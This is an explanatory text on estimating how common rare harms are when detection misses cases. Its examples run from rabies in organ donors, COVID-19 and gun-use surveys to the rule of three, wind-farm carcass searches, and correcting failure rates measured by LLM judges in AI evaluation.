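Organ donors are useful for estimating how common rabies is because a donor's infection can be discovered after death, when a recipient falls ill. Other methods also start with groups in which detection is unusually good, such as travellers or hospital patients, and extrapolate to everyone else.

### Organ donors with undiagnosed rabies

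In October 2024 a skunk scratched a man in Idaho. About five weeks later he became confused, hallucinated and had trouble swallowing, and two days after that he collapsed at home. Hospital staff did not know about the scratch at first and attributed his earlier symptoms to chronic illness. After he died, surgeons transplanted one of his kidneys into a man from Michigan, who developed rabies about five weeks later and also died. *Human-to-Human Rabies Transmission via Solid Organ Transplantation* (Earnest, Carter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CDC then found genetic material from the virus in a stored biopsy of the donor's other kidney. Without the transplant, the donor's death would probably never have been counted as a rabies death.

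Kim and colleagues use such cases to estimate how many rabies deaths doctors miss. Patients with diagnosed rabies do not become donors, so infected donors come only from the missed deaths. Suppose that rabies is as common among donors as among everyone who dies, and that every infected donor comes to light through a recipient. The expected counts are then

reported deaths = all deaths × rabies share × sensitivity

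revealed donors ≈ donors × rabies share × (1 − sensitivity)

The rabies share is unknown, but it cancels when one line is divided by the other. Rearranging gives

missed deaths = revealed donors × (all deaths ÷ donors)

sensitivity = reported deaths ÷ (reported deaths + missed deaths)

The United States had 60 confirmed rabies cases and three revealed donors from 2000 to 2024. *The US Only Diagnoses 7% of Its Human Rabies Cases, Study Finds* (Dockrill, 2026) reports on a comment article from the same Oxford institute that projects the three donors to about 856 cases nationwide, which implies one donor for every 285 deaths. Adding the 855 missed deaths (3 × 285) to the 60 confirmed cases gives 915, so the sensitivity is 60 ÷ 915, or 6.6%. Kim and colleagues fit each year separately and get 6.1%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 21.1%. The hand calculation would have given 9.5% with two donors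 and 5% with four.

In China, four infected donors were identified between 2015 and 2024. The estimated sensitivity there is 28.7% (interval 14.8% to 56.5%), which gives an estimated 581 deaths in 2024, compared with 167 reported.

The assumption that every infected donor is eventually identified could easily be wrong. In the Idaho case, the heart and lungs went to a training facility, and the three people who received corneal grafts had them removed and got preventive treatment in time. Only the kidney recipient fell ill, and his doctors suspected rabies partly because a donor questionnaire mentioned the skunk. If other infected donors went unnoticed, the true sensitivity is even lower than the estimate.

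### Whether donors are typical

The estimate depends even more on whether donors have the same rabies risk as everyone else who dies. If their risk is four times as high, each donor found to have had rabies represents a quarter as many missed deaths.

| Donors' rabies risk, relative to everyone who dies | Sensitivity, United States | Sensitivity, China |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.6% | 9.2% |
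| Equal | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| Four times | about 21% | about 62% |

Kim and colleagues tested only equal and lower risks, so the last row applies their equations to a higher risk. If the special group has a quarter of the general risk, the estimated US total for 2024 rises from 75 deaths to 287, and the Chinese total from 581 to 1,820.

Organ donors in China plausibly have a lower risk of rabies than the general population, because dogs still spread the disease there and it mostly affects poor communities with little access to transplant hospitals. An earlier model, based on dog bites and treatment, estimated about 6,000 Chinese deaths a year. The donor method gives a similar figure for 2015 if donors had between a quarter and half of the general risk. Screening could also lower donors' risk in both countries, because it may exclude people who die of unexplained brain inflammation.

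There is a good argument for a higher risk in the United States. Most people who die are old, while organ donors are mostly younger people who die in hospital after a severe brain injury. Rabies kills people of all ages and attacks the brain, so its victims may be much more likely to become donors than other people who die. About a quarter of US deaths occur before age 65. If nearly all donors and rabies victims were below that age, the comparison group would be about a quarter as large, and the sensitivity would be close to the 21% in the table.

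The data on donors do not settle this. *Wild and Domestic Animal Exposure among Deceased Persons Referred for Organ Procurement* (McCormick, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 4,555 potential US donors. Within the previous year, a mammal had bitten or scratched 5.3% of those accepted and 5.3% of those rejected. This suggests that screening does not remove people with animal contact, but the study did not compare donors with the general population. The relatives who supplied the information reported no bat exposures, although bats cause most US rabies deaths.

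The CDC's view is less pessimistic. Healio's *Study* (2026) quotes Shama Cash-Goldwasser, a CDC medical officer, as estimating that up to 50% of US rabies deaths go undetected, but gives no calculation. In *Rabies is Still Here*, a 2026 CDC briefing for clinicians, her colleague Ryan Wallace said the agency was still analysing its detection rate. He mentioned a Californian study of unexplained brain inflammation that found three missed rabies deaths over about 20 years. California has about an eighth of the US population, so the donor estimate implies roughly 85 missed deaths there in that time. The estimate and the study are compatible only if the study included a small share of the missed cases.

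According to Dockrill, the Oxford researchers calculated that donors would need about 14 times the general risk for the official count to be complete. But by the equations above, a risk that high would still leave about 61 missed deaths beside the 60 reported ones, a sensitivity of 50%, which is the lowest consistent with the CDC officer's estimate. Chance could account for much of the difference, since the upper end of the donor interval would already reach about 52% if donors had four times the general risk. Doctors in the United States probably miss many rabies deaths, but three donors are too few to tell whether they miss half of them or nearly all.

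### Travellers as a sample

Travellers can serve the same purpose when the country they arrive in has better surveillance than the one they left. On 17 January 2020, when Wuhan had 41 confirmed cases of the new coronavirus, Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City, China*, which based its estimate on three cases that other countries had found in people arriving from the city.

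About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. The researchers assumed that an infected person could travel for about ten days before anyone detected the illness. The chance that an infected person flew abroad in that time was 3,300 × 10 ÷ 19 million, or about 1 in 576. Three exported cases therefore implied about 1,700 cases in the city, with a published 95% interval from 427 to 4,471. Even the lower end was ten times the official count. If other countries had missed some infected arrivals, the true number would have been higher.

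The calculation assumes that travellers are as likely to be infected as residents, which can be badly wrong for salmonella. Tourists eat in different places from residents and may lack immunity to local strains, and doctors at home may be quicker to order a stool test for someone who has just been abroad. These differences can make the recorded infection rate much higher among returning tourists than among residents, and may help explain the implausibly high multipliers that Gibbons and colleagues found in some traveller studies. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries that attract similar tourists, but this ranks the countries instead of estimating a total.

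### Predicting missed deaths from hospital records

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, American hospitals routinely tested their patients, but many people died elsewhere without being tested. A study in *Science Advances*, which HealthDay (2026) dates to 18 March 2026, used the better-documented hospital deaths to look for COVID-19 among deaths outside hospitals.

Researchers trained a machine-learning model on the death certificates of infected patients who had died in hospital. They then applied it to people who had died outside hospitals and whose certificates gave causes such as pneumonia or diabetes. The Associated Press reports that they estimated as many as 155,000 unrecognised COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, beyond the roughly 840,000 recorded on death certificates. That corresponds to a sensitivity of 84%, or a multiplier of 1.18. The missed deaths were more common among Hispanic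 people and other people of colour, so the official count is also unreliable for comparing groups.

The estimate can only be as accurate as the hospital certificates. If hospital doctors missed infections or wrongly attributed other deaths to COVID-19, the model would reproduce their mistakes. The patterns must also hold outside hospitals, and the model alone cannot show whether they do.

In a made-up example of how this could fail, 1,000 people die with pneumonia, 300 of them from COVID-19. If 80% of the COVID-19 patients die in hospital but only half of the others do, COVID-19 causes 240 of the 590 hospital deaths, or 41%. Applying that share to the 410 deaths elsewhere gives 167 COVID-19 deaths, when the true number is 60. The error would go the other way if COVID-19 patients were less likely to reach a hospital. Taking account of age, place and date of death can reduce the error, but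 only if these explain why some people went to hospital. Testing a random sample of people who died at home would be a more direct check.

### Excess deaths

To estimate excess deaths, researchers count deaths from all causes and subtract the number they would have expected without the pandemic. This method doesn't use cause-of-death records, so the total doesn't depend on whether the people who died were tested or whether a coroner wrote "pneumonia" instead of "COVID-19".

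The United States recorded about 2.85 million deaths in 2019, and about 6.85 million in 2020 and 2021 together. If deaths had stayed at the 2019 level, there would have been 5.71 million over the two years. The excess is about 1.14 million, or 300,000 more than the COVID-19 deaths on certificates. But the population was growing and ageing. If deaths would have risen by 1% a year without the pandemic, the excess falls to about 1.05 million, and the gap to about 210,000. This small change in the assumed trend lowers the estimate of uncounted deaths by nearly 90,000, more than half of the study's 155,000.

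The two methods also measure different things. Excess deaths include indirect deaths, such as those of people who died because hospitals were full or who overdosed after losing access to addiction treatment. Deaths that the pandemic prevented, for instance from flu, lower the excess total. The death-certificate study tries to count only deaths among infected people. According to the Associated Press, its overall result was close to those of other studies of pandemic deaths. This agreement suggests that the rough size of the undercount is right, but the results could also agree because indirect deaths offset errors in one of the methods.

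Counting excess deaths works only when the harm is large compared with the uncertainty in the expected number of deaths, so it can't measure most rare harms. For example, the estimated 75 American rabies deaths in 2024 would be undetectable within the normal variation of a total of around 3 million.

### Crimes that victims did not report

Criminologists can survey people directly. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In 2023, victims said that the police knew of about 45% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. Correcting for the crimes police don't know of therefore means multiplying the number they do know of by about 2.2 for violent crime and 3.3 for property crime.

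A multiplier from a survey covers only the people and crimes in the survey. Murder victims cannot answer questions, and household interviewers do not reach people who live on the street or in prison. The police may not record a crime even when the victim reports it. Respondents also forget incidents or place them in the wrong year. Interviewers in the national survey return to the same households every six months, which helps them recognise an event that somebody has already reported.

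A few mistaken reports make little difference to a survey's estimate of a common crime such as theft, but for a rare event they can outnumber the true reports.

### The dispute over defensive gun use

The best-known example concerns how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. In *Armed Resistance to Crime*, Kleck and Gertz (1995) surveyed 4,977 adults by telephone, and 66 of them, about 1.33%, said they had used a gun against another person in self-defence in the previous year. Multiplying that percentage by 190 million adults gives about 2.5 million people. Estimates from the national victim survey for around the same period were about 80,000 incidents a year.

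In *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use*, Hemenway (1997) argued that the larger figure was mostly false positives. If 80,000 was right, a survey of this size would include about two people who had really used a gun in self-defence. The other 64 who reported doing so would be mistaken or untruthful, and a false-positive rate of only 1.3% would produce that many. People might exaggerate a confrontation to look brave, or report an incident from several years ago as if it had happened in the past year.

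Kleck and Gertz replied in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation* (1997) that Hemenway had considered errors in only one direction. They argued that many people who defend themselves with a gun are carrying it illegally, so they have a reason to hide the incident from an interviewer. They also argued that an invented story would have been hard to keep up through the survey's detailed follow-up questions.

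The Rogan-Gladen formula shows how much each kind of error matters. These are the estimates of the true number that correspond to the same 1.33% of respondents saying yes:

| False-positive rate | If everyone who used a gun says so | If half of them hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 million | 5.1 million |
| 0.5% | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 630,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1.3% | 58,000 | 117,000 |

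Kleck and Gertz are right that concealment could double the total, but a false-positive rate of 1.3% instead of zero would divide it by more than 40. The ordinary sampling interval, about 1.9 to 3.2 million, doesn't account for either kind of error.

Nobody knows the gun survey's false-positive rate. Hemenway pointed to a 1994 poll in which 10% of adults said they had seen an alien spacecraft, and 6% of those, or 0.6% of all respondents, said they had been in contact with aliens. The same rate of false positives in the gun survey would account for nearly half of its yes answers. The poll shows that false answers can be this common, but people may answer a question about aliens less seriously than one about crime.

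His comparison with burglary figures is harder to dismiss. The gun survey implied that people had used guns against burglars about 845,000 times in a year. According to victim surveys, somebody was definitely at home in about 1.3 million burglaries. About 42% of households owned a gun, and in two-thirds of the occupied homes the victims slept through the burglary. That leaves about 180,000 burglaries in which an awake victim could have used a household gun. Kleck and Gertz objected that victim surveys themselves miss many defensive gun uses. But even if every awake gun owner had used the gun, the surveys would have to miss more than three-quarters of such burglaries for the figures to agree.

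The national survey has the opposite weakness. Interviewers ask about self-defence only after a respondent has described a crime, so the survey misses people who scared off a stranger and did not think of themselves as crime victims. Restricting the question this way also limits false positives. If 1 in 20 respondents describes a crime, a 1.3% false-positive rate among them adds about 120,000 false defensive gun users to the national estimate, compared with about 2.5 million when interviewers ask everybody.

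The evidence therefore counts strongly against 2.5 million, but it does not establish that 80,000 is right. Another survey that asks everybody the same question would probably repeat the false positives, even with ten times as many respondents. Researchers would learn more by seeking permission to compare yes answers with police records, since respondents said the police knew about many of the incidents.

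## What few or no detections can show

People who look for a rare harm often find no cases. Multiplying the count to adjust for missed cases doesn't help then, because the result remains zero. But they can work out how common the harm could be and still go undetected.

### The rule of three

If a harm occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

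(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of n patients has a complication, the *rule of three* gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the complication rate. At any higher rate, there would have been at least one case more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report series of more than 30 operations without complications. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%.

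*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a well-known made-up example. An injection used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new product has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new product's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old product's risk. If both were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients, so the result gives almost no evidence about which is safer.

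Eypasch and colleagues call the bound the "maximum risk", but the true rate can be higher. The bound also applies to the rate, not to the number of future cases. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, note that people have wrongly used three as a 95% limit on the cases in a second run of the same length. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the chance of more than three cases would be about 1 in 16, so they suggest a limit of four.

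### When the detector misses cases

With an imperfect detector, a trial produces a detection with probability sensitivity × p. Putting this in place of p gives

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity)

If 10,000 trials produce no detections, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.0003 for a perfect detector, 0.001 for one with a sensitivity of 0.30, and 0.0025 for one with a sensitivity of 0.12. Specificity does not affect these bounds, because a count of zero includes no false positives.

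If there are a few verified detections, the 3 becomes a larger number. For one detection, it is the expected count m at which the chance of seeing one or none is 5%. That chance is e^(−m) × (1 + m), and solving for m gives 4.74. The bounds for 10,000 trials are:

| Verified detections | Replaces the 3 | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.30 | Sensitivity 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
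| 1 | 4.74 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.0006 | 0.0021 | 0.0052 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 | 0.0065 |

A single detection raises the upper bound on the harm's rate by little more than half compared with no detections. It also proves that the harm occurs, which no number of trials without a detection can disprove.

The last two columns could describe the same detector, the one that flagged 6 of 20 known harms in an earlier example. Its estimated sensitivity was 0.30, with a 95% interval extending down to 0.12. Using the lower end gives a cautious bound of 0.0025. This bound holds with at least 92.5% confidence, because the interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true sensitivity and the bound has a further 5% chance of being too low even if the sensitivity is right. One can also average the chance of finding nothing over all plausible sensitivities. If every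 sensitivity was equally plausible before the 20 cases, this gives a bound of about 0.0011, close to the 0.001 that comes from using the 0.30 estimate alone.

Neither method helps if the 20 known harms were easier to detect than most. If the detector never flags some kind of harm, the formula divides by zero, and no number of trials can bound that harm's rate.

### How many trials a claim needs

Turning the formula around gives the number of trials needed to support a claimed rate if none of them produces a detection:

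trials = 3 ÷ (claimed rate × sensitivity)

Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes 100,000 trials if the detector has a sensitivity of 0.30, and 250,000 if its sensitivity is 0.12.

Such a test can easily fail even when the claim is true. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 50,000, one-fifth of the claimed rate. The 100,000 trials would produce 0.6 detections on average, and the chance of seeing none, and so passing, is only 55%. If the planners allow for one detection, they have to use 4.74 in place of 3, which means about 158,000 trials, but the chance of passing rises to 75%. They have to decide before they start how many detections to allow. If they keep adding trials until the bound looks good, it no longer has its stated confidence.

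### Trials that are not independent

Suppose 100 hospitals each treat 100 patients and see no cases of some harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the rate per patient. But perhaps the harm comes from a faulty machine that injures 1 in 20 patients at any hospital that has one, and nobody elsewhere. A hospital with the machine would almost certainly have seen a case, so seeing no cases is almost equivalent to checking all 100 hospitals and finding no faulty machines. By the same rule, up to 3% of hospitals could still have one. The bound on the rate per patient is then 3% × 1/20 = 0.0015, five times the first bound.

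If the machine injured every patient, the bound would be 3%, as if the study had included only 100 patients. When nobody knows how strongly cases cluster, 3 divided by the number of clusters is a safe bound for a perfect detector. Spreading the same number of patients over more hospitals lowers the bound. With 50 patients at each of 200 hospitals, the bound for a machine that injures 1 in 20 patients falls to about 0.08%.

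### Showing that a herd or region is free of disease

Vets have to deal with clustering when they survey animals to show that a region is free of an infection. They first choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection that the survey must be able to detect. The chance of missing an infection at that level in a large herd is

(1 − design prevalence × sensitivity)^(animals tested)

If 5% of the animals in a large population are infected (the design prevalence) and the test is perfect, the chance that 59 randomly sampled animals all test negative is about 5%. If the test detects only 60% of infected animals (a sensitivity of 0.60), it takes a sample of 99 to bring the chance that low.

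For a region, the same calculation uses herds in place of animals. A survey that must detect infection in 1% of herds, and has a 95% chance of recognising an infected herd, needs 314 herds, or about 31,000 animals at 99 per herd. Treating all animals as independent would suggest that 10,000 are enough. If those 10,000 came from only 101 herds, the survey would have a 62% chance of finding the infection.

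Tests can also give false positives. With a specificity of 99%, there is only a 37% chance that 99 disease-free animals will all test negative, so vets need a better test to recheck any positives.

Calling a region that passes "free" means only that infection is probably below the design prevalence. That standard is reasonable for a contagious disease, which usually spreads beyond one animal in an infected herd, but less so for an infection that spreads slowly or has only just arrived.

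Calculating the probability that the region is free of infection also requires an estimate of how likely infection was before the survey. If there was a 50% chance of infection at the design prevalence, a negative result from a survey with 95% sensitivity raises the probability that the region is uninfected from 50% to 95%. If the chance of infection was only 10%, the same result raises that probability from 90% to 99.4%.

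### Searches that find no dead birds

The US Geological Survey developed a method called *evidence of absence* for rare birds and bats killed at wind farms. It relies partly on the planted-carcass trials described earlier. Its central quantity is g, the probability that searchers find an animal that the turbines kill, which is the sensitivity of the whole search.

Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues (2015), in *Calculations of overall probability of detection g at Foote Creek Rim*, work through the links for large birds at a wind farm in Wyoming:

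- **Coverage.** Searchers visited half of the turbines every 28 days and covered the ground within 63 metres of each, where about 80% of carcasses should land. Together this gives 40%.
- **Persistence.** Scavengers had taken 43% of trial carcasses by day 28. But birds die throughout the interval, so most carcasses are much fresher when the next search comes, and about 90% are still there.
- **Searcher efficiency.** Searchers found 135 of 146 planted large birds, or 92%.

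Multiplying these gives 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.33. The published figure is slightly higher, at 0.335, because searchers can later find some carcasses they missed at first. The persistence and efficiency figures come from trials held one or two years before the searches. *Improving inferences in population studies of rare species that are detected imperfectly* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2005) recommends borrowing information like this when data are scarce, but doing so assumes that conditions stayed similar.

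If M birds died, the chance of finding none is (1 − g)^M. At a g of 0.335, that is 67% for one death and 13% for five. The method then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying each chance by the prior probability of that number of deaths and scaling the results to add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each possible total after the search. The method uses the posterior to set an upper limit, M*, so that the total has a chosen probability of being at or below it.

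The guide by Dalthorp, Huso and Dail (2017), *Evidence of Absence (v2.0) Software User Guide*, uses a prior that gives m deaths a weight of √(m + 1) − √m, so that larger totals count for less. The software's first version gave every total the same weight. After a search that finds nothing, and treating g as exactly known, the two priors lead to these results:

| g | 95% limit on deaths, equal weights | 95% limit, newer prior | Probability of no deaths, equal weights | Probability of no deaths, newer prior |
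|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 91% |
| 0.335 | 7 | 4 | 34% | 62% |
| 0.08 | 35 | 23 | 8% | 31% |

Regulators use these limits to enforce *incidental take permits*, which allow a project to kill a limited number of protected animals by accident. The guide's made-up project may kill 60 over 30 years. If M* rises above 60, the operator has to take measures such as slowing the turbines. In simulations of this project, M* passes 60 on average in year 20 if it has to be right with 50% probability, and in year 15 if it has to be right with 80% probability. Dalthorp and Huso (2015) point out in *A framework for decision points to trigger adaptive management actions* that overestimating deaths can force the operator into expensive and unjustified measures, while underestimating them can let a threatened population decline unnoticed.

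Operators can also use the method to plan searches. In one of the guide's examples, searching every three days with 40% searcher efficiency and 55% coverage gives a g of 0.25. With 75% coverage, searching every six days is enough to reach the same g.

Some monitoring plans are much weaker. USGS's *Some Approaches to Accounting for Incidental Carcass Discoveries in Non-Monitored Years* considers a plan with a g of 0.15 in the first year and no formal searches in the next four. If deaths are spread evenly over the five years and nobody counts carcasses that maintenance crews come across, the average g is 0.03. A count of zero would then be compatible with nearly 100 deaths.

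### Whether to use a prior

If a permit allowed 30 deaths, a search that found nothing with a detection probability (g) of 0.08 would fail under the old prior and pass under the new one. *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* (Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues, 2015) found that the prior clearly affects M*, the upper bound on the number of deaths, when g is below about 0.15 and hardly matters when g is above about 0.45.

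Estimates of the yearly death rate are just as sensitive to the prior. After one such year without a carcass, the guide gives a 57% probability that turbines kill more than two animals a year on average, using a standard prior that favours low rates. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability would be 85%.

The best argument for using a prior is that people nearly always know something about the rate already. Winkler and colleagues point out that treating all rates as equally likely gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react badly to an injection, which nobody believes. They also show that a cautious bound on one rate can lead to underestimating a risk calculated from it. A screening test for a rare disorder had produced no false positives in about 13,000 newborns when a co-author's daughter tested positive. Her chance of having the disorder was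 about 2% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and about 5% using their best estimate, which was based on a prior. The bound gave the lower figure because it assumed a higher rate of false positives.

Their own prior for the new injection shows the danger. Its average is the old product's risk of 0.15%, which sounds neutral, and after 167 patients without a reaction it gives an upper limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. But the prior also assigns a probability of about two-thirds to a risk below one in a million. The trial data add very little, since there was a 78% chance of seeing no reactions even at the old risk. Someone who reads only the final 0.11% could easily attribute to the trial reassurance that came from the prior.

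A single best estimate can mislead in the same way. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest estimating the rate as 2/(5n) after n trials with no events. In one example, a hospital had 2 complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, changed its procedure, and then had none in 125. Their formula gives 0.0032 for the new procedure against 0.004 for the old, which they interpret as a reduction in risk. But even if the rate had stayed at 0.004, there was a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions. With this formula, any run of more than 100 insertions without a complication would look like an improvement.

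The rule of three is a classical bound that works for zero counts, but classical statistics lacks a useful best estimate, since the obvious one is zero. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, goes too far in finding no acceptable classical solution and concluding that zero counts need a Bayesian one. Bayesians do not agree on a default prior. Tuyl and colleagues favour a prior that gives every rate equal weight, partly because it reproduces the rule of three, while Dalthorp and colleagues dropped it because the resulting limits are too high more often than they should be.

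The case for reporting only the upper bound is strongest when whoever chooses the prior benefits from a low answer. A wind farm operator cannot lower the bound, 3/(n × sensitivity), by assuming few deaths, and readers can combine it with their own priors. But the bound doesn't give the probability that a permit limit has been exceeded, and some decisions need that probability. Whoever publishes it should also publish the bound, the number of trials and the sensitivity, and show how the answer changes under other priors.

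*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking experts only whether certain borderline priors are plausible, which is easier than getting them to agree on a single prior. A regulator could work out which priors would reverse the decision and ask the experts about those. If the experts find some of them plausible, the search was too weak to settle the decision, and the operator should search more ground or use dogs.

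## Testing AI systems when the judge misses failures

People who test an AI system can run it a million times if they have the money, whereas searchers at a wind farm can only look for deaths that have already occurred. The testers can't read a million results, so they usually have another AI model judge them, and that model makes mistakes too.

### From prompts to a failure rate

An automated test starts with a set of prompts, which are questions or tasks for the system. Testers run the system on each prompt, often many times, because its output varies. One complete run is a *rollout*. An *LLM judge*, a large language model given a written description of the failure, reads each rollout and returns a verdict or a score. If it returns a score, the testers pick a threshold and flag every rollout that scores above it. Human reviewers may check some or all of the flags, but often the published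 rate just uses the judge's raw count.

A lower threshold raises the judge's sensitivity and lowers its specificity. Switching to a different judge can do the same, and overall agreement with humans is a poor guide to which judge is better. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, evaluates an offline medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. To choose a judge, Ren compared several models with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a given criterion. Counting an unmet criterion as a failure, some of the results were:

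| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 85.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 44.6% | 96.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 67.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 81.9% | 70.1% |

GPT-5 caught the most failures, but it agreed with the physicians less often than a judge that never flags anything would. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, mainly because the number of failures it flagged was closest to the physicians' count. That choice is reasonable if the flags will be counted without review, but the two counts will match only on answers that fail about as often as these did. If reviewers were going to check every flag, GPT-5 would have been the better choice.

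### Which class counts as positive

Here a failure is always the positive case. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same convention, but Lee and colleagues count a correct answer as positive, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa.

In their standard example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its sensitivity to failures is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.90. If half of all answers are wrong, the judge flags 40% of them, and the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true rate of 50%. Swapping sensitivity and specificity in the formula gives 17%, which looks plausible. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the same swap gives −28%, which is obviously a mistake.

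### Correcting the count with human labels

Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to LLM judges, using a human-labelled validation sample, which papers on LLM judges call a *calibration set*. They simulated the judge just described with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, whatever the true rate was.

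They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. For six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Labelling failures and successes in equal numbers is usually inefficient. Lee and colleagues derive a better split, which in terms of failures is

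failures labelled ÷ successes labelled ≈ [flag rate ÷ (1 − flag rate)] × √[(1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − specificity)]

They suggest labelling a pilot sample of about ten cases in each class to get rough error rates, then using the rule to allocate the remaining labels.

This works poorly for rare failures. In the running example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.999, so ten successes would almost certainly produce no false flags. The usual adjustment adds one flagged and one unflagged case, which would make the estimated rate of false flags 1 in 12, about 80 times too high. The rule also assumes the judge is accurate enough that its flag rate is close to the true failure rate, but here the flag rate is ten times the true rate. Even with the correct error rates, the rule would give one labelled failure per 37 successes, whereas minimising the variance directly gives one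 per 690. If reviewers check every flag, the labels should go to failures instead.

The labels might also be better spent without the judge. Suppose reviewers can label a fixed number of randomly chosen rollouts, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. Lee and colleagues show that, with unlimited judged rollouts, the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than the human labels alone only if

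true rate × (1 − true rate) ≥ accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (2 × accuracy − 1)²

where accuracy is the shared value of sensitivity and specificity. If half of the rollouts fail, the judge needs an accuracy of about 85%. If 1 in 10,000 fails, the judge can be wrong about no more than roughly 1 in 10,000 rollouts of each kind. In their 2026 conference poster, Lee and colleagues report that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was yet good enough to beat human labels alone, even though win rates are much easier to estimate than rare failures.

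### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same data but doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a judge flags 1,500 of 10,000 rollouts. Humans label another 500, drawn at random from the same source, and find 50 failures. The judge flags 70 of those 500, including 35 of the failures. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled rollouts, which is 15%.
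2. On the labelled rollouts, subtract the human failure rate from the judge's flag rate. This gives 14% − 10% = 4 points.
3. Subtract that difference from the first figure, leaving 11%.

Another way to write this is

estimate = human failure rate in the labelled sample + weight × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the labelled sample)

In PPI, a weight determines how strongly the estimate reacts when the judge flags a larger share of the rest of the data than of the labelled sample. Ordinary PPI uses a weight of 1, while a refinement called PPI++ picks the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction can be written in the same form, with a weight of 1 ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

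The last two columns of this table apply the same methods to the running example, with a million judged rollouts and 10,000 random human labels:

| Method | Weight | Estimate | Weight, running example | Standard error, failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 100 |
| PPI++ | 0.44 | 10.4% | 0.03 | 100 |
| PPI | 1 | 11.0% | 1 | 330 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.61 | 11.6% | 3.3 | 1,070 |

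Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, because Rogan-Gladen's weight is further from the best one. With plenty of judged rollouts, the best weight is about the failure rate among flagged rollouts minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. That difference can't exceed 1, while the Rogan-Gladen weight is always above 1 unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, a method equivalent to PPI++ in large samples did best, followed by PPI. The paper's lay summary makes a weaker claim, that the calibration-based approach is "often, though not always, more reliable".

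For a rare failure, the ranking hardly matters. In the running example, only 3% of the judge's flags are real failures, so PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts almost no weight and reduces the variance by less than 1%. Ordinary PPI is worse than not using the verdicts at all. The 10,000 random labels contain one failure on average, which is too few to be informative whatever weight the verdicts get.

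### When the labelled cases differ from the test

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled rollouts are a random subset of the test data. Lee and colleagues instead consider testers who label a calibration set once, in advance, and reuse it for later tests where the failure rate may differ. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case, but PPI becomes biased because the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate depends on how common failures are.

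The bias can be large if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test set. If half the calibration rollouts fail, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 40% of that set, which is 10 points below the true rate. PPI therefore adds 10 points to the judge's rate on the test set. If 5% of the test rollouts fail, the judge flags 13%, which PPI raises to 23% and Rogan-Gladen corrects to 5%.

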